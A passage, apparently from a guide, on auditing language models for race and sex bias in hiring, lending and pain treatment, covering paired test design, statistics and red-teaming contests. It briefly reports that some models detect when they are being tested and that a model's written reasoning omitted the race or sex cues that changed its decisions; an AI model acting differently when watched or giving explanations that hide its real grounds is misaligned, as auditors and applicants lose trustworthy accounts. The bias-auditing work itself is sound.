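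Real applications are the most realistic base cases, but they contain clues that can contradict the cue, such as a women's college or a mention of a husband. Gaebler and colleagues removed these clues and randomly assigned each applicant one of three large Texas universities. They then changed the name, title and pronouns to make eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. When asked to state the applicant's race and sex, the models mostly gave the intended answers.

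A tester can also have a language model write the cases. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, warn that a model asked to change the cue in a résumé may also change how qualified the candidate seems. They therefore generate neutral résumés first and add the cue in a separate step. They also recommend using one family of models to write the résumés and another to score them, because a model may give higher scores to text in its own style.

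The cases have to leave the model something to decide. In a pilot, Young and Matthews described patients who had already rated their own pain, and asked four models how severe the pain was. Two models copied the patient's rating every time, and the other two copied it in 61 and 83 percent of answers. A test like that would show no bias in almost any model. For the main study, the researchers replaced the rating with a description of the patient's behavior.

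The answer format determines how small a shift the test can detect. A yes-or-no answer shows only the shifts that change the decision. A rating can reveal smaller ones, but the tester has to work out which rating would have got someone hired. Vohra and Ravikiran found that asking a model to rank candidates can give a different result from asking it to rate them.

Models normally choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, a model always takes the most likely word, so it should give the same answer every time, though in practice answers can still vary. Gao and colleagues used a temperature of zero, which makes each answer easy to interpret but exaggerates some shifts in probability and hides others. If a name lowers the probability of "yes" from 90 to 60 percent, the answer is still yes, but a drop from 51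 to 49 percent changes it to no.

Gaebler and colleagues kept each model's default temperature, and ratings of the same application varied by around half a point. Young and Matthews used a temperature of 0.7 and asked each question several times. Where they could, they gave both versions of a case the same seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices, so that chance would affect both versions alike. Sharing a seed made no noticeable difference in half of the set-ups that accepted one.

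Finally, the tester runs the cases and records every response, including refusals and answers in the wrong format. Gao and colleagues excluded answers without a yes or a no, which does little harm if such answers are rare or equally common in both groups. In Gaebler and colleagues' test, most models gave an unusable answer less than 2 percent of the time, but Mixtral 8x7B did so 25.7 percent of the time, and 6.3 points more often for Asian applicants than for white ones. If an employer's software treated unusable answers as rejections, this difference would put Asian applicants at a disadvantage, and a tester who had dropped those answers would miss it. It is safer to count unusable answers by group and calculate the gap both with and without them.

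### Seeing both answers

Unlike an employer, a model that starts each conversation afresh can't connect two versions of the same résumé. The tester can therefore observe both Y(w) and Y(b), the outcomes under a white-sounding and a Black-sounding name, for the same application. Some models can still detect that they are being tested, however.

A pair is discordant if its two versions receive different decisions. At a temperature of zero, a discordant pair is close to direct evidence that changing the name changed the decision, but it does not establish that race was the reason.

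Asking a model about one patient a thousand times measures its answer about that patient very precisely, but reveals nothing about how it answers for other patients. Repeats only reduce the noise within each case, so the tester needs many different cases.

The results also go out of date quickly. Human employers' tendencies can last from one wave of applications to the next, but a company may treat applicants differently as soon as it replaces its language model, so each new release needs a new test.

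### Fourteen models and one hiring question

Gao and colleagues based their test on the experiment with 108 large employers. They sampled 6,007 entry-level job ads to match the mix of firms in that experiment and took names from the same lists. For each ad, they built four pairs of profiles that were identical apart from the name. After they dropped a few incomplete ads, each model judged 24,024 pairs. Eight developers had released the models between May 2023 and April 2026.

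The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, had a yes rate 2.12 percentage points higher for white-sounding names than for Black-sounding ones. Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. The two smallest of the nine gaps would no longer be statistically significant after a correction for testing fourteen models.

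The results for sex were similar. Thirteen models each judged 48,048 pairs that differed in the applicant's sex. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the other twelve favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no significant gap. The table gives the results for six of the models. A positive number means the model favoured white-sounding or male names.

| Model | Racial gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
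|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not significant | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

Gao and colleagues found that models favouring Black-sounding names also tended to favour women. Claude 3 Haiku was an exception, with the largest gender gap and no clear racial gap. Testers therefore can't assume that a model with no gap on one characteristic has none on another.

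Many individual decisions also went against the average. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black-sounding names, and it decided differently for the two names in 3,643 pairs, or 15 percent of the total. A gap of 3.01 points means it favoured the Black-sounding name in about 2,180 of these pairs and the white-sounding name in about 1,460. At a temperature of zero, little of this disagreement should come from random word choice. Much of it probably comes from the effects of individual names, which partly cancel out in the average.

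The researchers suggest that post-training, in which developers shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned from a large body of text, first reversed the bias and then began to remove it. OpenAI's models fit this account. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white-sounding names, GPT-4o-mini (2024) favoured Black-sounding names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini (2026) showed no clear preference. But GPT-3.5-turbo is the only 2023 model in the test, so the claim that older models favoured white applicants rests on one model.

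Gao and colleagues also say that GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap was larger than the one among human employers, which they give as 1.6 points and describe as adjusted for employer and occupation. Kline and colleagues' own paper reports a gap of 2.1 points among employers. The adjustment should change little, because the experiment was designed to send each job as many Black names as white ones. The model looks about a third more biased than the employers if their gap is 1.6 points, but almost exactly as biased if it is 2.1. That match may be partly a coincidence, since the employers were choosing among real competitors and the model saw one profile at a time.

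### Real applications for teaching jobs

Gaebler and colleagues used real job applications. Their earlier draft, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, describes how they obtained 1,373 applications to a large Texas school district through a public records request and kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview.

The study began with the measure regulators use. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most favoured group. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio of 80 percent or less is a warning sign. When GPT-3.5 rated the original applications, the result depended on the rating an applicant needed to be selected. If applicants needed a 5, Black and Hispanic applicants were selected at higher rates than white ones.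 If a 4 was enough, white applicants had the higher rate, and if a 3 was enough, the rates were nearly equal.

These ratios were too imprecise to support any conclusion. Each applicant belongs to only one racial group, so the ratio compares different people, and some groups were small. Only about 80 applicants were Hispanic. If a quarter of them got the top rating, their ratio at that threshold depended on about 20 people. More applicants would make the ratio more precise, but it still couldn't show whether the model favoured a group or the group's applicants were better.

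The paired test avoids both problems because every application appears in all eight versions. Across eleven models, women received slightly higher ratings than men, and applicants with Black, Hispanic or Asian names generally received slightly higher ratings than those with white names. Gaebler and colleagues calculated that these differences would change hiring rates by a few percentage points, with the largest change where the employer demanded the highest rating.

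The pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, replaced the district with a mostly white one in West Virginia, or told the model to follow federal guidance against discrimination. They ran these checks only on GPT-3.5, so the results don't show how sensitive the other ten models were to the prompt.

### Adding a real company to the prompt

An instruction not to discriminate had seemed more effective in other tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether it still worked when the prompt looked more like a real employer's. They changed the names on résumés from the information technology sector and added one of four warnings against bias to every prompt. In this simple version of the test, the gaps were about 2 points or less in four open models, whose internal workings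 anyone can inspect.

The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. The models also favoured women, usually by less. The gaps stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks removed Meta's statements about diversity, which they had suspected were the cause.

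The racial gap disappeared when the three commercial models had to write out their reasoning before answering. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. The researchers used an older version of Claude for that condition because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. A stricter standard changes which candidates are borderline, and a slight preference matters most for those candidates, so the gap may have grown without the preference getting stronger.

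The written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or sex changed. None of the explanations mentioned race or sex.

They also tried to remove the bias by editing the four open models as they ran. At each layer, a model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for text about Black people and for text about white people, and used the difference between the averages to define a "race direction". They found a direction for sex in the same way. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the two groups:

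*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v* is the original list of activations and *u* is the direction, scaled to a length of 1. The product *v*·*u* measures how far the activations lie along that direction, and *b* is the midpoint. The edit reduced every gap to below 2.5 points, and most to below 1.

In another experiment, résumés contained no names but mentioned an alumni group from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured the résumés that mentioned Howard or Morehouse. The edit reduced this preference too, even though the researchers had found the race direction without using colleges. This suggests that the models were inferring race from the college, not just responding to its prestige or location.

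### Pain and opioids

Doctors in the United States give patients from ethnic minorities less pain treatment than white patients. To find out whether language models do the same, Young and Matthews gave them cases that varied the patient's race (white, Black, Hispanic or Asian) and sex. The prompt either stated these or suggested them through the patient's name. The models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. The researchers compared the answers for each patient with those for a white man who had the same symptoms.

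The first study used four open models and six cases. The second used 17 models in 24 configurations, for example with reasoning on or off. For most configurations, it added 50 cases written by a clinician. None of the second study's 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the clinician's cases, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points, and the data were precise enough to rule out differences much larger than a quarter of a point.

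The evidence on opioids is weaker. In the clinician's cases, the largest difference in how often a model offered an opioid was about 10 percentage points, and the data could not rule out somewhat larger differences. Because the first study had only six cases, it could not rule out differences of about 20 points. When the researchers corrected only for the comparisons within each test of a model, six differences remained significant. All six favoured Black patients and came from prompts that stated the patient's race.

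A test needs several names for each group because a single name can create the appearance of group bias. Gemma 3 12B appeared to rate white men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's, but almost all of the difference came from one of the two white male names, Greg Baker. The other patients' pain scored an average of 0.13 points higher than his, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only white man in the test, the model would have seemed biased against white men. Young and Matthews didn't formally test the difference between the two names, so it may itself be noise.

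The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. Depending on the configuration, 6 to 93 percent of answers recommended the high opioid dose for the same white man. Results also varied between two copies of the same model, Gemma 3 12B. The copy on an online service recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often than a compressed copy on the researchers' computer. The two copies also differed in their software and prompt format, so the compression may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, a hospital can't rely on a test of the same model in a different set-up.

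### Why the results point in different directions

Most of these hiring tests found that models favoured Black and female applicants, but tests of other decisions have found the opposite. Bowen and colleagues altered the race and credit scores on real loan applications. Models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants, according to Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*. Young and Matthews also cite *What's in a Name?* (2024), which found that models gave less favourable advice about people whose names suggested they were women or from a racial minority.

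A model's age can explain only part of the disagreement. GPT-3.5 favoured white and male applicants in Gao and colleagues' test but slightly favoured women and minorities in Gaebler and colleagues'. The two teams may have used different versions of it, but they also gave it very different tasks. Gao's team asked for a single word about a short profile, while Gaebler's asked for a considered assessment of a résumé and an interview.

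Gaebler and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both suspect that training meant to correct bias has overcorrected it. Neither team tested this by comparing a model before and after that training. If they are right, the overcorrection might be strongest in tasks like those developers trained on, which would help explain why results differ between hiring and lending. This is speculation until someone tests the same models on both tasks with the same names.

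The wording of a prompt can shift the results for or against a group. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) asked six small open models to rate how well a job suited a candidate whose race or sex the prompt stated outright. Women received lower ratings when the ad used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and candidates who weren't white received lower ratings when it used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". The job titles changed along with the wording in the experiment on sex, though not in the one on race, so the type of job may explain some of the result for women. Karvonen and Marks also added text about the employer, but the resulting gaps in their test favoured Black and female candidates.

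The cue also matters, since labels, names and dialect can produce different gaps in the same model. The way a tester groups the applicants matters too. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a test of five leading models, which favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage. A tester who compared only Black and white women would have missed the bias against Black men, and one who averaged over both sexes might have found little or no racial gap.

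Published tests usually differ in several of these respects at once, so comparing them can't show which difference caused their results to disagree. Still, the disagreement means that no single figure describes how biased "AI" is, or even how biased one model is across all its uses.

### What a yes-or-no prompt leaves out

An employer is unlikely to use a model the way Gao and colleagues did. Their prompt included a job title but no job description or instructions from the company. The model could not reason before answering, and it judged each candidate separately. Karvonen and Marks added details about the company but acknowledge that their prompts also usually lacked a detailed job description.

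Many hiring systems don't produce a yes-or-no decision. In the kind that Yashwant and colleagues describe, software first extracts skills and experience from each résumé. A second program turns the résumé and the job ad into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. The system then ranks the candidates by similarity and passes the top few to a recruiter. Bias could enter at any of these stages, for example if the software extracts information less accurately from some groups' résumés.

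When candidates are ranked, the effect of a small bias also depends on their position. Suppose 500 people apply and the recruiter sees the top 20. A slight drop in score makes no difference to someone in 3rd or 300th place, but the person in 20th place can lose an interview. When Yashwant and colleagues tried their method on 100 invented candidates for five jobs, the cues barely changed the scores or the shortlists, but a measure of how far candidates moved in the ranking gave a borderline result. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) simulated screening by similarity and found significant discrimination by some systems, especially against Black men.

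Where possible, the tester should therefore submit the paired applications to the employer's whole system, with its real job ads, instructions and settings, and record who reaches the shortlist. Yashwant and colleagues automated their test because companies retrain these systems too often for testers to write new résumés by hand each time. A tester with access only to the underlying model can still try several companies' details, levels of selectivity and answer formats, and report the gap for each.

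## Analysing the results of paired tests

A paired test of a language model produces thousands of pairs of yes-or-no answers. The tester then has to work out whether the answers favour one group, by how much, and how much of the difference could be due to chance. GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to the 24,024 pairs in the hiring test by Gao and colleagues illustrate most of the steps.

### Counting the pairs that disagree

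The model gave both names the same answer in 22,628 pairs. In 953 pairs it said yes only to the white-sounding name, and in 443 only to the Black-sounding one. The gap is the difference between those two counts divided by the number of pairs:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

Subtracting one group's yes rate from the other's gives the same figure. A pair with two yeses adds one to each group's count of yeses, and a pair with two noes adds nothing to either, so these pairs don't affect the difference.

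This is why only the 1,396 discordant pairs carry information about direction. If names made no consistent difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way. We would then expect about 698 pairs to favour the white-sounding name, and 95 percent of the time the count would be within about 37 of that, but the actual count was 953.

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, turns this comparison into a single number. With *b* for the pairs that go one way and *c* for the pairs that go the other way,

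χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

The −1 is a small correction because counts are whole numbers. With no real lean, the result would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty, so chance can't plausibly explain a result of 186.

With fewer than about 25 discordant pairs, it is safer to calculate the coin-toss probability directly. Five tosses all land the same way 6.25 percent of the time, so a test needs at least six discordant pairs to reach the usual 5 percent level, even if thousands of other pairs agree.

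The number of pairs that agree still affects the size of the gap. If the same 953 and 443 disagreeing pairs had come from only 5,000 pairs in total, McNemar's statistic would still be 186, but the gap would be about 10 percentage points.

### How many pairs a test needs

Before running the test, the tester should choose the smallest gap worth finding and work out how many pairs it would take to find it. The usual target is 80 percent power, meaning that if a gap of that size exists, the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting it. For a paired test, a good approximation is

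pairs needed ≈ 7.85 × share of discordant pairs / gap²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent level and 0.84 to 80 percent power. GPT-3.5-turbo disagreed with itself in 5.8 percent of pairs, so finding a gap of one point would take

7.85 × 0.058 / 0.01² ≈ 4,550 pairs

Without pairing, the tester would compare two separate groups of applicants. If the model approved about half of them, each group would need about 39,000 cases. A 50 percent approval rate requires the largest groups. GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91 percent, and at that rate each group would need about 12,900 cases, nearly three times the number of pairs.

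The number of pairs needed to detect a gap rises with the share of discordant pairs. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 15 percent of pairs, so detecting a one-point gap in that model would take about 11,900 pairs. Detecting a gap half that size would take four times as many. The easiest way to estimate the discordant share before a full test is to run a few hundred pairs.

These formulas cover one characteristic at a time. A tester who varies *K* characteristics at once, each with two possible values, has 2^K versions of each case to compare. *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response* (Pashley, 2025) extends the sample-size calculations to such designs.

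### Pairs that share an advert or a name

McNemar's test treats every pair as separate evidence. But Gao and colleagues built four pairs for each job advert, and something in an advert might make the model lean the same way in all four. If the four always agreed, 24,024 pairs would contain no more information than 6,006. In less extreme cases, a standard approximation is

effective number of pairs = actual number / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

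where *m* is the number of pairs per advert and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With four pairs and a correlation of 0.2, the 24,024 pairs would be worth about 15,000.

Gao and colleagues dealt with this by resampling whole adverts, keeping each advert's pairs together. They drew 6,006 adverts at random from their 6,006, so some came up several times and others not at all. They calculated the gap in this new sample and repeated the process 2,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the results ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points. Calculating the interval as if all the pairs were independent gives the same two figures, so sharing an advert made almost no difference here.

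Clustering matters more with human employers. If an employer has already filled a job, it will probably ignore every application for it. In the experiment with 108 large companies, Kline and colleagues therefore grouped applications by job when they calculated their standard errors. Most jobs received four applications from each racial group, so an employer that called every applicant for a job, or none, treated the groups equally and added little noise to the estimate of the racial gap. But a job could by chance receive applications from six women and two men, and if the employer called them all, the estimated sex gap would shift towards women. As a result, the standard error was 0.30 percentage points for sex and 0.17 for race, although both comparisons used the same applications. Measuring the sex gap as precisely as the racial gap would have taken about three times as many applications.

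Names form clusters too. Gao and colleagues reused a limited list of names and resampled the adverts but not the names. Their interval therefore describes only how the model treats the names on that list. A different list might produce a gap outside that interval, and adding more adverts would not reveal this.

### Many comparisons at once

At the 5 percent significance level, a test of one unbiased model has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If fourteen unbiased models are tested and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 percent.

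The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by the number of comparisons. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if there were no real gap, and with fourteen models it must be below 0.0036. Ten of Gao and colleagues' fourteen models had racial gaps with p-values below 0.05, and all but Grok-4.1-fast (0.019) and Gemini-2.5-flash (0.041) also meet the stricter threshold.

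The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm, which makes real gaps harder to find as the number of comparisons grows. With 1,386 comparisons, the number in Young and Matthews' second study of pain treatment, the threshold would be about 0.00004. A tester who can tolerate a few mistakes may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results reported as real. The standard method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position *k* with 0.05 × *k* / 14. The tester accepts the last result whose p-value falls below its limit, and every result ranked before it. That result is Grok, which is ninth with a limit of 0.032, since Gemini is tenth and misses its limit of 0.036. This method therefore leaves nine findings, compared with eight under Bonferroni.

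Another approach is to test several comparisons together. Kline and colleagues examined whether eight other résumé features had different effects for Black and white applicants. Two of the differences were significant on their own. One was in the effect of having a female name, and the other was in the effect of listing an LGBTQ club, which lowered contact rates by 1.6 percentage points for white applicants but not for Black ones. A joint test of all eight differences gave a p-value of 0.065. The researchers took this as a sign that the two results were not just noise, but the p-value is above the usual 0.05 threshold, and both results need confirmation from other experiments.

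None of these methods can correct for unreported comparisons. If a tester tries ten prompts and publishes only the one with the largest gap, the p-value is misleading. Kline and colleagues registered their analysis plan, which lets readers check what they had set out to compare.

### Showing that a gap is small

A result that isn't statistically significant may come from an unbiased model or from a test too imprecise to find the bias. An equivalence test distinguishes between these possibilities. The tester chooses a margin in advance, such as half a point in either direction, and asks whether the data rule out a larger gap. At the 5 percent level, this means checking that the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies inside the margin. Gao and colleagues published 95 percent intervals, which make the check slightly stricter because they are wider. In this table, a positive gap favours white-sounding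 or male names.

| Model and comparison | Gap (points) | 95% interval | Clearly different from zero? | Clearly within half a point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, race | +2.12 | +1.82 to +2.43 | Yes | No |
| Llama-3.3-70B, race | −0.16 | −0.40 to +0.07 | No | Yes |
| GPT-oss-120b, race | −0.16 | −0.61 to +0.27 | No | No |
| Gemma-4-31B, sex | −0.18 | −0.34 to −0.03 | Yes | Yes |

Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-oss-120b have the same estimated gap, and neither gap would be significant in an ordinary test. But only Llama's interval fits inside the margin. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in three times as many pairs as Llama, which made its estimate less precise. Its 90 percent interval would be narrower but still extend slightly past −0.5. Gemma's preference for women is probably real, although it is no longer significant after a correction for testing thirteen models, and it is smaller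 than the margin either way.

No amount of data can show that a gap is exactly zero, so the tester has to choose a margin, the largest gap that will count as acceptable. A margin of half a point might be reasonable for a first screening of résumés but too generous for a decision about bail. The tester has to set the margin before seeing the results, since almost any model would pass if the tester could widen it afterwards.

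### What one employer's reply can prove

All these calculations describe an average over many decisions. A regulator, or a rejected applicant, usually wants to know about one employer.

One unfavourable pair proves little about whether an employer discriminates. An employer who ignores names and calls a random quarter of applicants will call only the white-named applicant in 19 percent of pairs (0.25 × 0.75), and only the Black-named applicant equally often. If 1,000 such employers were each tested with one pair, almost 190 would appear to discriminate against Black applicants even though they ignore names.

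How suspicious we should be also depends on how common discrimination is. *Reasonable Doubt* (Kline and Walters, 2020), a later version of *Audits as Evidence*, estimated this from whole experiments and used the estimate to judge individual jobs. Bayesian methods start with a belief about how likely discrimination is before seeing an employer's replies. The paper's approach, called empirical Bayes, takes that belief from the data on all the employers together.

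In the Boston and Chicago experiment, they estimated that at least 13 percent of jobs had different callback probabilities for the two races. Among employers that called one of the two white-named applicants and neither Black-named one, they estimated that at least 58 percent were discriminating. The estimate was at least 72 percent among employers that called both white-named applicants and neither Black-named one. That might justify an investigation, but up to 28 percent of these employers may not have been discriminating.

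Even these minimums are uncertain. Using data from a later experiment with recent graduates (Nunley et al., 2015), Kline and Walters estimated that at least 85 percent of employers with the two-to-none pattern discriminated against Black applicants. When they fitted a more specific model to the same data, in which 17 percent of all employers discriminated, the estimate fell to 62 percent, below the supposed minimum. The strength of the evidence against an employer therefore depends partly on the statistician's assumptions.

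Sending more applications to each job makes discrimination easier to detect. Kline and Walters used the more specific model to simulate a regulator who investigates a job only when it is at least 80 percent likely to discriminate. With two pairs of applications per job, the regulator would catch almost none of the jobs that discriminate. A conventional significance test at the 1 percent level would trigger more investigations, but most would be of jobs that don't discriminate. With five pairs, the regulator would catch about 7.5 percent of the jobs that discriminate and wrongly investigate fewer than 0.2 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 jobs, that means about 13 of the 170 that discriminate and at most one or two of the 830 that don't.

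These calculations assume that an employer's reply to one application doesn't depend on the others. Kline and Walters checked this assumption in experiments that sent four or eight applications per job and found no clear evidence against it. They expect it to fail if a tester sends many more.

### From one job to a named company

Testers can send far more applications to a company with many vacancies without any one manager noticing. Kline and colleagues sent up to 1,000 applications to each of 108 companies, but the results for each company were still noisy. One company in the car sales and services sector contacted white applicants 9.5 percentage points more often than Black applicants, with a standard error of about 2 points. Because this was the largest gap among the 108 companies, chance probably inflated it, so the best estimate of that company's true gap is below 9.5 points.

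Shrinkage makes this adjustment by pulling each company's estimate towards the average for all of them:

adjusted gap = *w* × company's own gap + (1 − *w*) × average gap

*w* = variance of true gaps / (variance of true gaps + company's squared standard error)

The noisier the company's result, the smaller *w* is and the closer the adjusted gap is to the average. Here *w* is 1.85² / (1.85² + 1.97²), or 0.47, because the true gaps had a standard deviation of 1.85 points and this company's standard error was 1.97. With an average gap of 2.1 points, the adjusted gap is about 5.6 points.

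This simple version works best if the true gaps follow a bell curve. Kline and colleagues instead estimated the shape of the distribution and found that most companies had small gaps while a few had very large ones. Extreme results are more believable under this distribution, which puts this company's adjusted gap at about 8.4. They checked the method by adjusting the gaps from the first three waves of applications and comparing them with the gaps from the last two. After allowing for noise, the correlation was 0.7.

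Shrinkage estimates a company's gap partly from how other companies behave. A company could object to this, and it does resemble statistical discrimination by employers. But the adjustment at least favours the companies with the largest gaps, because it lowers their estimates.

Shrinkage is used to estimate how much a company discriminates. To decide which companies discriminate at all, Kline and colleagues controlled the false discovery rate. They tested each of the 108 companies for a gap against Black applicants, and 31 had p-values below 0.05. If no company discriminated, about five would have p-values that low by chance, so some of the 31 might not discriminate.

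To estimate how many, they needed to know how many companies don't discriminate. Large p-values come mostly from such companies, whose p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If no company discriminated, about 49 of the 108 would have p-values above 0.55. The actual number was 19, which suggests that at most 19/49, or 39 percent, of the companies don't discriminate. The false discovery rate at any cut-off is then

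false discovery rate ≈ cut-off × 0.39 / share of companies below the cut-off

At a cut-off of 0.05, this gives 0.05 × 0.39 / (31/108), or about 7 percent. Lowering the cut-off to 0.026 leaves 23 companies and a rate of 4.7 percent. Kline and colleagues concluded that these 23 discriminated against Black applicants, and that about one of them was probably a false alarm, though nobody can tell from the data which one.

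The number of companies identified depends on how the test is carried out, and other versions of the same test identified between 20 and 35 rather than 23. A test that also allowed for discrimination against white applicants identified only 8, because testing for discrimination in both directions makes it harder to establish in either. Testing only for discrimination against Black applicants is defensible, since the data gave no sign that any company favoured them. For sex, where some companies favoured men and others favoured women, the researchers could identify only one company that discriminated, a clothing retailer that favoured women.

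A company's gap could come from a few very biased managers or from mild bias in many places. Kline and colleagues calculated that employers discriminated against Black names for at least 7 percent of all the jobs in the experiment, and for at least 20 percent of the jobs at the 23 companies. The true shares may be much higher.

The 2022 paper withheld the companies' names, but *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) named 97 of them and gave each a grade. A full ranking would have put many companies in the wrong order, so the researchers placed one company below another only when they were confident enough that it was more biased. For a single pair of companies, their rule required at least 80 percent confidence. This produced three grades for race, with about 4 percent of pairs in the wrong order. The average racial gap in contact rates was 24 percent among the two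 companies with the worst grade and 3 percent among those with the best. Using each company's industry as extra evidence put nine companies in the worst grade but raised the share of pairs in the wrong order to 5.6 percent. The researchers caution that the grades are not a legal finding that any company broke the law.

### How much a gap matters

McNemar's statistic measures the strength of the evidence for a lean, and it grows with the number of pairs. Suppose Gao and colleagues had run only 240 pairs and found 10 that favoured the white-sounding name and 4 that favoured the Black-sounding one. The gap would be 2.5 points, slightly larger than the one they actually found, but the statistic would be only 1.8, far from significant. With enough pairs, even a gap of a hundredth of a point would be significant.

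Harm is easier to judge when the gap is converted into a number of decisions. If a model screens a million applications from the disadvantaged group, a one-point gap means 10,000 fewer approvals than the same applications would have received with the other group's names. If half the applications come from each group, the loss is 5,000. Among the human employers, Black applicants lost about 20 contacts per 1,000 applications. The 23 companies that Kline and colleagues identified accounted for about 37 percent of the lost contacts, so a regulator with limited staff could address much of the harm by starting with them.

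The gap is a net figure, so it may understate how many people are affected. In GPT-3.5-turbo's results, 4.0 percent of the profiles got a yes with the white-sounding name but a no with the Black-sounding one, and 1.8 percent got the reverse. At those rates, in a million applications from Black applicants, about 40,000 people would miss a callback that a white-sounding name would have brought them, and about 18,000 others would get one they would otherwise have missed.

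The same gap can also look trivial or serious depending on whether the tester compares approval rates or rejection rates. GPT-3.5-turbo approved about 90 percent of candidates with Black-sounding names and 92 percent of those with white-sounding names. The ratio of these rates is 0.98, far above the federal warning threshold of 0.8. But the model rejected about 10 percent of candidates with Black-sounding names and 8 percent of those with white-sounding names, so a Black-sounding name raised the risk of rejection by about a quarter. When nearly everyone passes the first screening for a job, the rejection rate may be more informative, because the harm falls entirely on the few people turned away.

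## Red-teaming and automated search for unlisted biases

A paired test can find only the biases its designer thought to look for. Swapping the names on résumés shows how a model responds to names, but not how it treats applicants who speak Spanish or write informally. Even a short loan application contains many details that might sway a decision, and nobody can list them all in advance. Red-teamers search for the details that do affect decisions, either by hand or with a program.

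### Contests and bounties

A 2023 US executive order defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws", according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). Organisers of such an effort have to decide who takes part, what counts as a finding and who judges it.

In August 2023, 2,244 people at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, tested language models from companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They exchanged more than 165,000 messages with the models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The organisers reported eight models and more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics, as quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. Participants submitted 2,702 attempts. Judges accepted 76 percent of the submissions that claimed to show faulty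 maths, 61 percent of those on geographic misinformation and 45 percent of those on legal misinformation, ITPro Today reported.

Bias is harder to judge than an arithmetic error. If a model gives a woman condescending career advice, the judge can't tell whether her sex was the reason until someone asks the same question while posing as a man. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2024) lists the difficulty of measuring such harms among its main lessons.

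Participants at DEF CON in 2023 had looked for single examples of bad behaviour, according to AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*, but in 2024 the organisers asked them to write reports like those of professional evaluators. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how 495 participants tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and a panel from the institute's safety programme judged their reports. Participants won cash if they showed that the model's public documentation needed to disclose something more about its purpose, abilities or hazards, which required a pattern rather than a single bad answer. The bounty covered flaws of every kind. AI Village said at the time that it knew of contests for finding bias but of nobody who had tried paying bounties for bias reports.

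Singapore's media regulator and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a challenge in November 2024 to find content that is harmful in particular cultures and languages. They considered most red-teaming too focused on the West, according to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024).

An American experiment gives some support to recruiting testers from the groups that a bias might affect. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, recruited 24 people without technical training, half progressive and half conservative, to find harmless political statements that a content-moderation program would wrongly label toxic. The testers wrote some statements for their own side and some while pretending to belong to the other. Other participants then judged whether they might post the statements themselves, and approved those by genuine members of their side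 about twice as often as those by pretenders. Only six people did the judging, and the groups were political rather than ethnic, but the result suggests that outsiders are poor at guessing what members of a group would say.

### A model suggests and a person chooses

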